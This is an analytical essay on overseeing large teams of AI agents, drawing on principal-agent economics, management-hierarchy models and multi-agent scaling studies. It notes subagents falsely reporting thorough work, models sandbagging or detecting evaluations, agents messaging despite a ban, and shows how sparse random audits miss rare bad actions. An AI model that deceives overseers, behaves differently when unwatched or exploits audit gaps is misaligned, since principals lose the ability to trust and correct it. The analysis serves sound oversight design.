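# How to organise large groups of AI agents that no one can fully check

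## The problem of delegating to more agents than anyone can check

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, in a loop to pursue a goal. Several companies now offer systems in which one agent divides a task among dozens or hundreds of others, which work in parallel and return their results. Whoever assigned the task can read only a small part of their work. Merchants, governments and factory managers were delegating more work than they could check long before computers, and economists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem.

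One example of delegating to many AI agents is Agent Swarm, a feature that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for its Kimi models in January 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* describes using it to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. A main agent researches and defines the niches, then creates 100 more agents to search them in parallel. According to a later help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the user gets back a table of channel names, subscriber counts and descriptions. The table would have 300 rows if every search succeeded. This is the company's own account, and the number of agents is a little uncertain because the help page gives it as 300 in one sentence and 100 in a caption. The full details of the training method are also not public, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration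 Traces* (2026).

Moonshot AI promises users a live view of the task list, the tools in use, the websites visited, the reasoning and the progress of each agent, but there is too much for one person to check. The January version could make more than 1,500 tool calls in one task. At one minute per call, a person would need more than 25 hours to review work that the company estimates the agents finish in minutes.

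Most users will presumably look at the table and little else. If one of the niches is beekeeping, the table gives three names and three subscriber counts, but it doesn't show whether the agent compared twenty channels or copied the top of somebody else's list. Anyone who opened the log could probably find out. It is harder to establish why the agent passed over a fourth channel, because the reasoning that a language model writes out may not be the reasoning that produced its answer, as Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. The main agent sees less than the user could, because each searching agent keeps its own notes and passes on only its key conclusions. This is deliberate, to avoid overloading the main agent with material.

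### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

The standard vocabulary comes from economics. In *The Economic Theory of Agency*, Stephen Ross (1973) wrote that an agency relationship arises when one party, the agent, acts for or on behalf of another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. In the YouTube job, the user is the principal and the main agent is an orchestrator, which *SwarmBench* (2026) defines as the agent that plans the task, creates the other agents, coordinates them and combines their results. The 100 searchers are subagents, a term used earlier in agency law. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that a subagent in law is someone whom an agent appoints to do part of what the agent took on for the principal, and that the appointing agent answers for the subagent's conduct. The orchestrator is therefore an agent to the user and a principal to the subagents, so it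 has the difficulty of overseeing them as well as the opportunity to depart from what the user wants.

Hidden action means that the principal cannot see what the agent did. An employee on an hourly wage may work slowly, and a subagent may open three pages, stop, and report a thorough search. Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal does not. The seller of a used car knows its faults, and a subagent may leave out of its report a page it read that undercuts its answer. Arrow (1984) used these names in *The Economics of Agency*; the terms moral hazard and adverse selection are more common in textbooks. A principal can counter hidden action by inspecting the work or rewarding good results. When the hidden information is about the agent itself, such as a model's real ability or its readiness to cut corners, the principal needs to test the agent before giving it the job.

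In Kolt's view, a principal can rarely look at everything, because doing so costs too much or takes the expertise for which the principal hired the agent. An AI orchestrator in the human's place would not tire, but it too could only check so much. Rauba and colleagues note that it has a context window, a fixed amount of text that it can take in at once, and that models tend to lose details in long texts even when everything fits. An orchestrator that read everything its subagents read would also gain little by delegating.

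Researchers disagree about how far AI agents have motives of their own. Rauba and colleagues rest much of their case on experiments, many of them in simulated settings, in which models deceived people or resisted replacement. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they list controlled tests in which models underperformed on purpose or recognised that they were being evaluated. Kolt expects incompetence to cause trouble more often than disloyalty. For someone with 300 rows to check, a false subscriber count is just as wrong whether the agent was incompetent or disloyal. The principal wants faithful execution, meaning that the agent does the assigned task by permitted means and reports truthfully on it. Motive still matters for checking, because a deceitful agent may wait until nobody is looking,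 while a careless one errs at any time.

### What a 2 per cent check finds

Verification means finding out whether an agent did the work as reported, by inspecting it, testing it or repeating it. Suppose 100 agents take 200 actions each, 20,000 in all, and the principal has time to inspect 400 of them, or 2 per cent. If the principal picks the 400 at random, any given action has a 98 per cent chance of going unread. An agent that misbehaves in 10 of its actions escapes notice altogether with probability

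0.98^10 ≈ 0.82,

and one that misbehaves in 100 actions escapes with probability

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13.

(Strictly, the principal never draws the same action twice, which lowers both figures by less than one percentage point.)

The principal could spend the same 400 inspections in other ways, for instance by reading four random actions from every agent, or by reading everything that two randomly chosen agents did. The chance that one particular agent escapes then looks like this:

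| Bad actions, out of the agent's 200 | 400 drawn at random from all | 4 drawn from each agent | 2 agents read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 81% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 6% | 98% |

Spreading the inspections evenly is the best of these methods for catching an agent with a bad habit, because the inspector has many chances to see it. A principal who reads everything two agents did learns a lot about those two and nothing about the other 98. The top row is the same for each method because, with random inspection, the chance of finding a single bad act equals the share of all actions inspected. The principal would have to read 10,000 of the 20,000 actions to have an even chance of finding it.

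These figures overstate how well inspection works, because they hold only if inspectors recognise every bad action they read. If inspectors recognise only half of them, the 82 per cent rises to 90 and the 13 per cent to 37. The figures also depend on agents behaving the same whether or not someone is watching, which the tests that Tomašev and his co-authors list give some reason to doubt.

A single action can matter more than a hundred small ones. Tomašev and colleagues separate reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, executing a trade or deleting a database. Inspecting a deletion afterwards won't bring the data back. A principal who can tell beforehand which actions are irreversible should therefore not leave them to a random sample. If 300 of the 20,000 actions were irreversible, 400 inspections would be enough to check them all, provided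 that the agents had to wait for approval. Choosing work that a machine can check also helps. A computer can verify a mathematical proof of any length, while open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or an expensive reviewer.

Other AI agents could do some of the checking. Kolt calls this promising but perilous, because the monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and a principal who trusts the monitors may stop checking.

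### How contacts multiply

Agents that work together also affect one another. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 agents make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500. At one minute per pair, one person would need 45 minutes to check the group of 10, about two working weeks for the group of 100, and about four working years for the group of 1,000.

Any contact between agents can carry a useful correction, a mistake or a harmful instruction. Letting subagents talk only to the orchestrator limits 100 subagents to 100 contacts, but this has drawbacks too. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which the lead agent waits for each set of subagents to finish and cannot steer them while they work, and the subagents cannot coordinate with each other. In an early version, subagents received a short instruction to research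 the semiconductor shortage. One looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

Intermediate orchestrators can reduce the load on the one at the top, but they introduce some control loss, which is the share of the principal's intent that is lost as instructions and reports pass through layers. A rule against contact between agents also needs enforcement. In an OpenAI test in July 2026, agents that were meant to work alone exchanged messages anyway.

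### How AI agents differ from employees

Economists' preferred solution to hidden action is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Hard work gives a two-in-three chance of a $2,000 find and a one-in-three chance of a $500 find; slacking reverses the odds. The miner slacks on a fixed wage, so the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for the large find, gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433, even though the owner still cannot see the miner's effort.

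The arrangement works only if the miner wants the $100. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so there is no obvious reason bonuses, fines or dismissal would motivate them. A developer might make an agent care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest the bonus was meant to remove. If agents are indifferent to penalties, the case for checking only a sample of their work is also weaker. Economists have long studied monitors that catch shirking only some of the time, and Holmstrom (1979) discusses one such model. A modest chance of being caught may deter an employee who has a job to lose, but if an AI agent is indifferent to dismissal, sampling only helps the principal detect shirking.

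Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful about incentives because developers train these models to optimise objectives, which in their view makes the models closer to the economist's rational actor than people are. That may prove right for training. Their proposal lets a system's designer set payments and penalties, and also restrict which outcomes are possible. For an agent already at work, the restrictions are probably more dependable, because an agent without permission to delete the database cannot delete it, whatever its objectives.

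In other respects, the principal of AI agents is better off than an employer, because agents can leave a transcript of their work and employees do not. The transcript shows only what the agent did. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that the principal has no direct access to the agent's internal condition. The transcript is still useful. When users complained that agents were missing obvious information, Anthropic could not tell why until its engineers traced what the agents were doing.

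A principal can also stop an AI agent and restart it from the beginning, or give the same task to five copies and compare the answers. An employer can't repeat a test on a clerk this way, because the clerk would remember the first attempt. Anthropic found that its agents varied between runs even with identical prompts, so one good run proves little, and the principal needs a series of runs to estimate how often the agent fails. Anthropic's engineers also found restarts expensive enough that they built the system to resume from the point of an error. Rerunning an agent also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

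Copies also share faults. If one model has a blind spot, 100 agents running on it probably all have it, which engineers call correlated failure. Suppose each of the 100 agents makes the same bad move once. Then 100 of the 20,000 actions are bad, and a random check of 400 misses all of them only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for a single slip by one agent. The shared fault is easier to find, but it does a hundred times the damage if the inspector fails to recognise it. Because copies tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

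### Size, selection and containment

A principal who cannot watch the work has to settle most things before it starts. The principal must decide how many agents to use and in what structure, given that each added agent brings more capacity and more to check. The principal also has to find agents that will do as they were told when nobody is inspecting them. Some agent may still turn out to be compromised, meaning that it is faulty, deceived or working for someone else. Checking a sample of the work will most likely miss that agent's one serious act, so the principal has to limit beforehand what that act can affect.

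People have worked with large groups of AI agents for only a year or two, and much of the published record is companies describing their own products. Older organisations have faced parts of the problem for longer, and historians often know how they fared. Tomašev and colleagues borrow two ideas from management research: the span of control, which is the number of subordinates one supervisor can handle, and the finding that no single structure suits every task. Firms have tried spans of many sizes. Overseas trading companies had to choose agents they could not watch. Wartime resistance networks had to survive members who secretly worked for the enemy, which is harder than surviving ordinary carelessness. Computer engineers have long built reliable machines out of parts they expected to fail.

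AI agents take loosely worded instructions and report back in words, as employees do, but an operator can also duplicate, restart and outvote them, as with computer parts. Both comparisons have limits. Bonuses do little to motivate an agent that does not want money, and voting is much less useful when every voter runs the same model.

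## Management hierarchies: what is lost as a firm grows

A growing firm soon has more people than its owner can supervise. The owner can hire managers, but then has to supervise them and learns about the work second-hand. The number of people who report directly to a supervisor is called the span of control. For a given number of workers, narrower spans require more layers of managers. Early management writers looked for the largest span that one person could handle. Economists later asked whether a firm could keep growing by adding layers, or whether something lost at each layer would stop it.

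### Graicunas's count of relationships

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, published the best-known argument for narrow spans of control in 1933, and Gulick, Urwick and colleagues reprinted it in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937). It starts with a supervisor, Tom, who has two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom can deal with each man alone, which makes two relationships, or with either while the other is present, which makes two more. Dick and Harry also have opinions of each other, and Tom has to keep both opinions in mind when the two work together, so he has six relationships to think about.

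With n subordinates there are n single relationships, n(n − 1) cross relationships between subordinates, and n(2^n/2 − 1) relationships with groups. The total is

n(2^n/2 + n − 1).

Five subordinates give 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships, six give 222, and twelve give 24,708.

This is a count of possible relationships, not evidence of how many a person can manage. The total also depends on how groups and pairs are counted. Graicunas counted each group once for every member, but counting each group and each pair only once would give 41 relationships for five subordinates. To reach a limit, he assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. Four subordinates produce exactly those numbers, so his advice to have at most five subordinates, and preferably four, follows from that assumption. Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, a US Army War College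 monograph, adds that the formula leaves out how often each relationship matters.

Graicunas made an exception for routine work in which subordinates have little to do with one another. A British infantry general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. The exception would also cover a hundred AI agents searching separate YouTube niches, but not agents writing parts of one program.

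### Williamson's model of control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, focused more on layers of management. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass texts and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing. The original was an owl, and the last copy was recognisably a cat. People in these chains often believed they had passed on everything important. Williamson concluded that a firm would lose some control at each layer even if all its employees wanted what the owner wanted.

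In his model, the owner supervises s managers, each of them supervises s people, and so on down to the production workers. A fraction a of the superior's intentions survives each step down. If the firm has n layers, counting the owner as the first, it has s^(n−1) workers, and their useful output is proportional to

(as)^(n−1).

If a firm has four layers, counting the owner, and each manager supervises 8 people, the owner is three steps from the workers, of whom there are 8³ = 512. If 90 per cent of the owner's intent survives each step, 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, reaches the workers. The 512 workers then do as much of the intended work as about 373 would if no intent were lost.

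A fifth layer would still increase output, because each new layer multiplies it by 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. But the number of workers would grow eightfold, so wages would rise faster than revenue. Suppose a worker who did exactly what the owner intended would bring in twice their wage, and people in each layer earn double the pay of the layer below. Counting the owner's pay as a cost, the firm makes a profit of about 20 workers' wages with three layers and 66 with four, but loses about 81 with five. It is therefore most profitable with four layers and 512 workers.

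The best firm size is extremely sensitive to *a*, the fraction of intent that survives each step. If *a* were 0.95, the best firm would have eight layers and about 2.1 million workers. In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature, Mookherjee (2009) points out that Williamson took *a* as given and did not explain where the losses came from. A principal who wanted to use the formula to choose a size would first have to measure *a* quite precisely.

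With wider spans, a firm needs fewer layers and fewer managers, and it loses less intent if the loss at each step stays the same. But a supervisor with more subordinates has less time for each. Williamson therefore tried a version in which a, the fraction of intent preserved at each step, falls as the span s grows, according to a = exp(−ks²). The table compares four ways of organising 4,096 workers. The last column uses this formula, with k set so that a span of 8 preserves 90 per cent of intent at each step.

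| Span | Steps from owner to workers | Managers, including the owner | Intent that survives if every step keeps 90% | Intent that survives if wider spans weaken supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 53% | 85% |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 66% | 66% |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 73% | 28% |
| 64 | 2 | 65 | 81% | less than 0.001% |

The second assumption reverses the ranking, so narrow spans now preserve the most intent, although the firm needs 1,365 managers. The collapse at a span of 64 comes from the formula, in which doubling the span quadruples the exponent. Williamson also found that larger firms should have more layers and narrower spans, but Mookherjee notes that this result seems to depend on the same choice of formula.

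Control may also decay over time. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) simulated a boss with slightly wrong information, who asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers and gives worse orders in the next round. Control collapsed in eight of ten runs, and they conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. The simulation is weak support for that claim. Control did not collapse in an earlier version, where the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions. It collapsed only after they made the relationship steeper, with an exponent of 1.2.

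AI agents can avoid some of the copying errors in Bartlett's chains, because an orchestrator can paste the user's instruction word for word into every subagent's task. But reports still have to get shorter as they move up the hierarchy. If eight subagents each send the orchestrator a page, and the orchestrator sends one page to its own superior, it has cut seven-eighths of the text.

### Unannounced checks and the size of the firm

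The losses in Williamson's model can arise from honest misunderstanding, whereas Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, studied idleness. In their model, employees decide what fraction of the week to work. A supervisor divides the available time equally among subordinates and has some chance of discovering how long each one worked. Anyone caught idling loses pay for the idle time, while anyone the supervisor did not check gets the full wage. An owner who supervises alone cannot expand for long, because each new worker lowers everyone's chance of being checked, so the workers do less and less.

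The owner can instead hire supervisors and check on them in the same way. If the supervisors face the same chance of a check and earn the same wage as the workers, they put in the same effort. The owner can then keep adding layers on the same terms. Profit grows without limit as the firm adds layers if the firm earned more with the owner as its only supervisor than the owner could have earned by doing the production work alone.

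This changes if employees know when someone is checking, because they then work only while a supervisor is watching. Ten workers who each work half the week need five weeks of supervision between them. Their supervisors also need watching for as long as they work, so every level above, including the owner, would have to supply five weeks of supervision every week. An owner with one week available can keep only two workers busy half-time.

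AI agents may be closer to employees who know when they are being checked, since some models have recognised when they were being tested. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, even unannounced checks deter idleness only because employees mind losing pay. If an AI agent can detect checks or doesn't care about the penalty, adding supervisors as they describe won't keep it working.

Economists disagree about how far to trust the result. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee considers it fairly robust and describes later models, by Datta and by Tsumagari, in which firms can still grow without limit even though nobody can directly observe how hard the supervisors work.

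All of this assumes that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in 1986, in a model where a worker can bribe a supervisor to suppress evidence. Mookherjee describes two versions of the problem that reach different conclusions about firm size. In an example by Datta, the owner deters collusion by looking for inconsistencies between audits at successive layers. These become less likely to appear as the firm grows, so collusion limits its size. Tsumagari gives supervisors overlapping responsibilities, so that each one's reports can expose a neighbour's false ones, and the firm can expand sideways without limit. This is a reason to have several AI monitors check the same work independently, though copies of one model may all miss the same thing.

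### Shared output and exceptional problems

A supervisor may be able to see only what a group produced together, a situation Bengt Holmström analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose ten people share their output equally, and an extra hour of work by one of them would add $50. That person receives only $5 of it, and won't work the hour unless $5 makes up for the effort. Holmström showed that changing the shares does not solve the problem as long as the members keep everything they produce. An outsider can solve it by paying the team only if output reaches the level that full effort would produce, because anyone who slacks then loses their whole payment.

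An orchestrator has a similar difficulty if it receives one combined report from ten subagents. The system's designer can often avoid this problem by having each subagent submit its part separately.

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano models a firm in which workers solve common problems themselves and pass up to managers only the ones they cannot solve. The number of workers a manager can support therefore depends on how often they need help. If each worker meets 20 problems a week and solves 19, and the manager needs half an hour for each remaining problem, a manager working 40 hours a week can support 80 workers. If each worker solves only 18, the manager can support 40.

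Passing up only the problems that workers can't solve saves a great deal of the manager's attention, but workers have to recognise and report those problems. Garicano's model leaves out conflicts of interest, so its workers have no reason to hide anything. A subagent that mistakes a guess for a finding will not ask for help, and the orchestrator will treat the problem as solved.

### Spans and layers in real firms

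Lyndall Urwick turned Graicunas's count into a rule that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks. Many firms ignored it. Rogers describes a 1951 American Management Association survey of 141 companies. At the 100 with more than 5,000 employees, about three-quarters of the presidents had more than six direct reports, more than half had at least nine, and one had 24.

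*The Flattening Firm* (2006), by Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, gives more recent data on more than 300 large US firms. Between 1986 and 1998, the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by roughly a quarter. Large firms still kept several layers. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a 2002 thesis by Canbäck, reports that no US business had more than ten levels or more than a million employees at the time of its research.

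None of these figures shows which span works best. Firms choose spans to suit their work, so a successful company with wide spans may have work that needs little supervision. Firms can also have opposite reasons for using wide spans. Sears, Roebuck put 13 regional vice-presidents directly under its president, as part of a reorganisation meant to give senior executives more subordinates than they could supervise closely, so that those subordinates would take more responsibility. Ernest Dale, who ran the 1951 survey, thought that some presidents had many direct subordinates because they wanted to talk to more people themselves.

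Managers' habits also affect spans. Rogers recounts that Sears wanted wide spans in its shops, but some managers had added intermediate supervisors. The company moved those managers to shops with wide spans, and sent managers who liked to delegate to the shops with narrow ones. The delegating managers removed the intermediate supervisors, as Sears had hoped, but the others recreated their narrow spans. A survey of spans in those shops would therefore have reflected the managers' habits at least as much as the best way to run a shop.

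The best span may also differ between levels of one organisation. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* presents a model that minimises wages plus the cost of slow decisions, in which the best span generally widens towards the bottom. If wages don't matter, the best span is the same at every level. That case might better fit someone who can run extra AI supervisors cheaply but needs an answer quickly.

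### Ray's model of AI teams

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, used the same kind of economics to study how many AI agents a designer should employ and how to reward them. In his main model, identical agents each choose how much effort, meaning computing or other resources, to put into the work. An agent's cost rises with the square of its effort, and its bonus depends on the team's measured output.

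The measurement contains random error, and Ray assumes that its variance grows more than proportionally with the size of the team. He also assumes that the agents dislike unpredictable pay. A larger bonus makes them work harder, but it also makes their pay depend more on measurement error, and the designer has to compensate them for that. For a team of fixed size n, the best bonus is

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²),

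where q is the price of a unit of output, r is the agents' dislike of risk, and c is their cost of effort. The variance of the measurement error is G(n)σ².

Ray's main result is that a designer should respond to noisier measurement mostly by changing the size of the team. When G(n) = n² and rcσ² = 0.01, the best team has ten agents and the best bonus is half the price of output. If the measurement noise, σ², quadruples, the best team shrinks to five and the best bonus stays the same. A designer who kept all ten agents would have to cut the bonus to a fifth of the price of output, and would earn 20 per cent less than with five.

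Ray's theorem is narrower than his abstract, which presents constant incentives as a general result. As noise increases, the best bonus stays the same only if G is a power function, such as n² or n³. For other functions it falls, though by less than in a team of fixed size.

Ray then adds a supervisor, possibly another AI agent, which uses resources to make the measurement more accurate. A supervisor that needs fewer resources to do this should have a larger team. If G(n) = n², halving the resources it needs doubles the best team size. In this case, hiring the supervisor is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the best team size.

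He also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. With G(n) = n², profit in his formula is proportional to 1/(c³k), where c is the workers' cost and k is the supervisor's cost of monitoring. Suppose two groups of workers have costs of 1 and 2, and two supervisors also have costs of 1 and 2. Matching the best with the best gives a total profit of 1 + 1/16, or about 1.06. The reverse pairing gives 1/8 + 1/2, or about 0.63. Better workers produce more, and a good supervisor lets the designer employ more of them.

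In this model, a bad worker only costs more for the same effort and cannot delete a database or send a false report. A principal worried about such actions might reasonably assign the best supervisor to the least reliable agents.

Language-model agents also differ from Ray's agents in how they respond to rewards. Ray compares his agents to those in reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward, and treats the language model mainly as a tool for communication. Developers use rewards to train language models too, but a training reward changes the model, whereas Ray's bonus is an offer that an agent responds to while working. A designer could promise a bonus in the agent's instructions, but there is little reason to expect that doubling it would double a language model's effort, as it does in Ray's model.

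The dislike of risk is harder to carry over to AI agents. Ray suggests that low pay might exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down, which could apply to a trading agent that pays for its own computing. When the user pays for everything, the agent's dislike of risk, r, is probably zero. With G(n) = n², Ray's formula then puts no limit on the best team size, because measurement error no longer costs the designer anything.

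Ray's assumption about measurement error could still be useful, since it doesn't depend on what the agents want. He leaves empirical tests to later research. One test would be to give teams of 10, 20 and 40 agents tasks with known answers and measure how fast the supervisor's errors grow with team size.

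## AI teams from one agent to ten thousand: what size and structure change

Ray's model ties the best size of an AI team to costs and measurement error, but it doesn't show what happens when real language models work together. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave the same tasks to teams of different sizes and designs. Some found that results got worse with more than a handful of agents, while OpenAI has put 10,000 to work on one problem. The findings differ partly because each study held something different fixed, such as the budget, the time allowed or the share of the evidence that one agent could see.

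### Five designs on an equal budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most controlled of these comparisons, at Google and MIT. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

- Independent: three agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the task among three subagents, which do not talk to each other, and then checks and combines what they return, for up to five rounds.
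- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds, with none in charge.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also send each other some messages.

The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same tools and prompts, and about the same number of tokens (words or parts of words), an average of 4,800 per attempt. A team therefore had to divide among its agents the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

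The last two columns of the table give the relative change in the success rate when a team replaced the single agent.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
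| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best on Workbench and BrowseComp-Plus, with gains of 6 and 9 per cent. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent, so using a team regardless of the task gained nothing on average.

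The agents' logs help explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe and put six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used much of its budget on messages about a task that one agent could do alone. In Finance Agent, by contrast, one subagent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and covered too little of the material.

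Teams also took more turns, or rounds of reasoning and response. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team about 44. If both used 4,800 tokens, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team had 108. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. It predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn, or a sentence or two. They conclude that with a fixed number of tokens, each agent has too few to reason with once a team grows beyond three or four.

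That ceiling depends on the token budget. It does not apply to a principal who gives ten agents ten times as many tokens as one, and pays for them. Even within the study, in a side test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that where one agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, the benefit of extra agents will probably not outweigh the overhead of coordinating them. On the two benchmarks with the fewest tasks, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. The coefficient that produces the 45 per cent threshold did not stay significant when they allowed for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105).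 One coefficient that did stay significant shows that teams do well on the tasks where a single agent does well.

Three newer models, tested only on web search, still gained from teamwork. GPT-5.2 went from 45 per cent alone to 48 per cent in its best team, and Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36 to 50. With the original models, the formula that Kim and colleagues use to choose a design had picked the right one in 87 per cent of held-out cases. It picked the hybrid design for all three newer models, but another team design did better each time.

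### Errors, orchestrators and subagents

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the logs, how much extra computation results from coordination failures. They do not count wrong answers. Overall, independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53 per cent rate for single agents. Centralised teams failed on 54 per cent.

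The independent design also had no way to correct mistakes, since its aggregator neither compared the answers nor took a vote. A principal could easily add a vote, so the 17.2 figure is a poor guide to how well parallel agents can perform.

An orchestrator did catch some kinds of error. Agents in centralised teams overlooked something already established at a rate of 8 per cent, against a baseline of 16 to 25 per cent. Hybrid teams, whose members had more ways to contact each other, had misunderstandings and conflicts over who was doing what at a rate of 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in centralised teams.

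A principal with only a few strong models also has to decide which roles to give them. On the web-search benchmark, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one in all three model families. The success rates were 42 and 37 per cent with Claude models, 23 and 18 with Gemini, and 21 and 19 with GPT-5 models. The gaps are small for a benchmark of 100 questions, although they are all in the same direction. In these tests the subagents did the searching, so the orchestrator depended on the pages they found.

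### Groups in which each agent sees a fragment

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from Harvard and NTT Research, examined groups whose members each hold a different piece of the evidence. The agents must identify which of 28 countries a flag belongs to, but each sees only a fragment one-sixteenth the size of the flag. At each step in the main version, a randomly chosen agent sends another agent its guess and a one-sentence reason. Each agent remembers the last eight messages it received.

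A group reached consensus if at least 85 per cent of its members finally named the same country. It was polarised if no country reached 85 per cent and at least two countries each had a quarter of the members. Among groups of 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o, the average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16. The table gives ranges because Pavlova and Tanaka counted the results again with stricter and looser cut-offs.

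| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

There were about 40 games at each size, and about five fewer reached the correct consensus with 128 agents than with 16, a difference that could be chance. The change in how groups failed is much larger. At least ten of the four-agent groups agreed on the wrong country, but none of the 128-agent groups did. When the large groups failed, they split, usually between the right country and a plausible alternative.

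Pavlova and Tanaka explain the split with a simplified model. Suppose the flag is Yemen's, which has red, white and black stripes. An agent that sees black can rule out Austria, whose flag is red, white and red. An agent that sees only red and white may settle on Austria, and many fragments leave an agent unsure and ready to copy others. In one setting of the model, 29 per cent of fragments settle the matter for the true country and 16 per cent settle it for the rival. The chance that nobody in a group of N holds a deciding fragment for the true country is then

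(1 − 0.29)^N,

which is 25 per cent for a group of 4 and 0.4 per cent for a group of 16. The chance that nobody holds a fragment favouring the rival falls from 50 to 6 per cent. Small groups therefore often lack the evidence they need. Large groups nearly always contain some agents that are sure of the right answer and some that are sure of the wrong one, and neither side converts the other.

This does not fully explain the peak at 16. As Pavlova and Tanaka acknowledge, the model gives a peak in average accuracy only when they feed in the mix of evidence from the actual games, and that peak is at 32.

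When 4 agents agreed, they were wrong between a third and two-fifths of the time. When 128 agents agreed, which happened in 14 or 15 games, they were right every time. For a principal who sees only the final answers, agreement in a large group was therefore better evidence than agreement in a small one, because the members had seen different fragments. Agreement among a hundred copies of one model that had all read the same web page would be weaker evidence.

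Small design changes mattered about as much as size. In a version where all the agents could see each other's guesses, one line of the instructions told them to rely mostly on their own fragment. Changing that line to give others' guesses more weight raised accuracy from 54 to 81 per cent. But when agents talked in pairs, trusting others too much led them to repeat each other's mistakes. The best groups mixed GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, although the two were about equally accurate alone, apparently because they made different errors.

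In another version, eight agents reported to a manager that saw no part of the flag. With the same agents below them, GPT-5.4 managers were right 57 per cent of the time and GPT-4o managers 48 per cent. A stronger manager helped here, whereas Kim and colleagues found that stronger agents were more useful as subagents. The flag manager's job is different because it has to weigh conflicting reports on evidence that nobody can go back and collect.

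Agents can also fail to agree when the task involves no facts to discover. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number when no member had a reason to prefer any particular one. Every agent could send its proposal and reasons to all the others. Even with no faulty members, the groups did not reliably reach valid agreement, and larger groups did worse.

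### Fixed order and free choice of role

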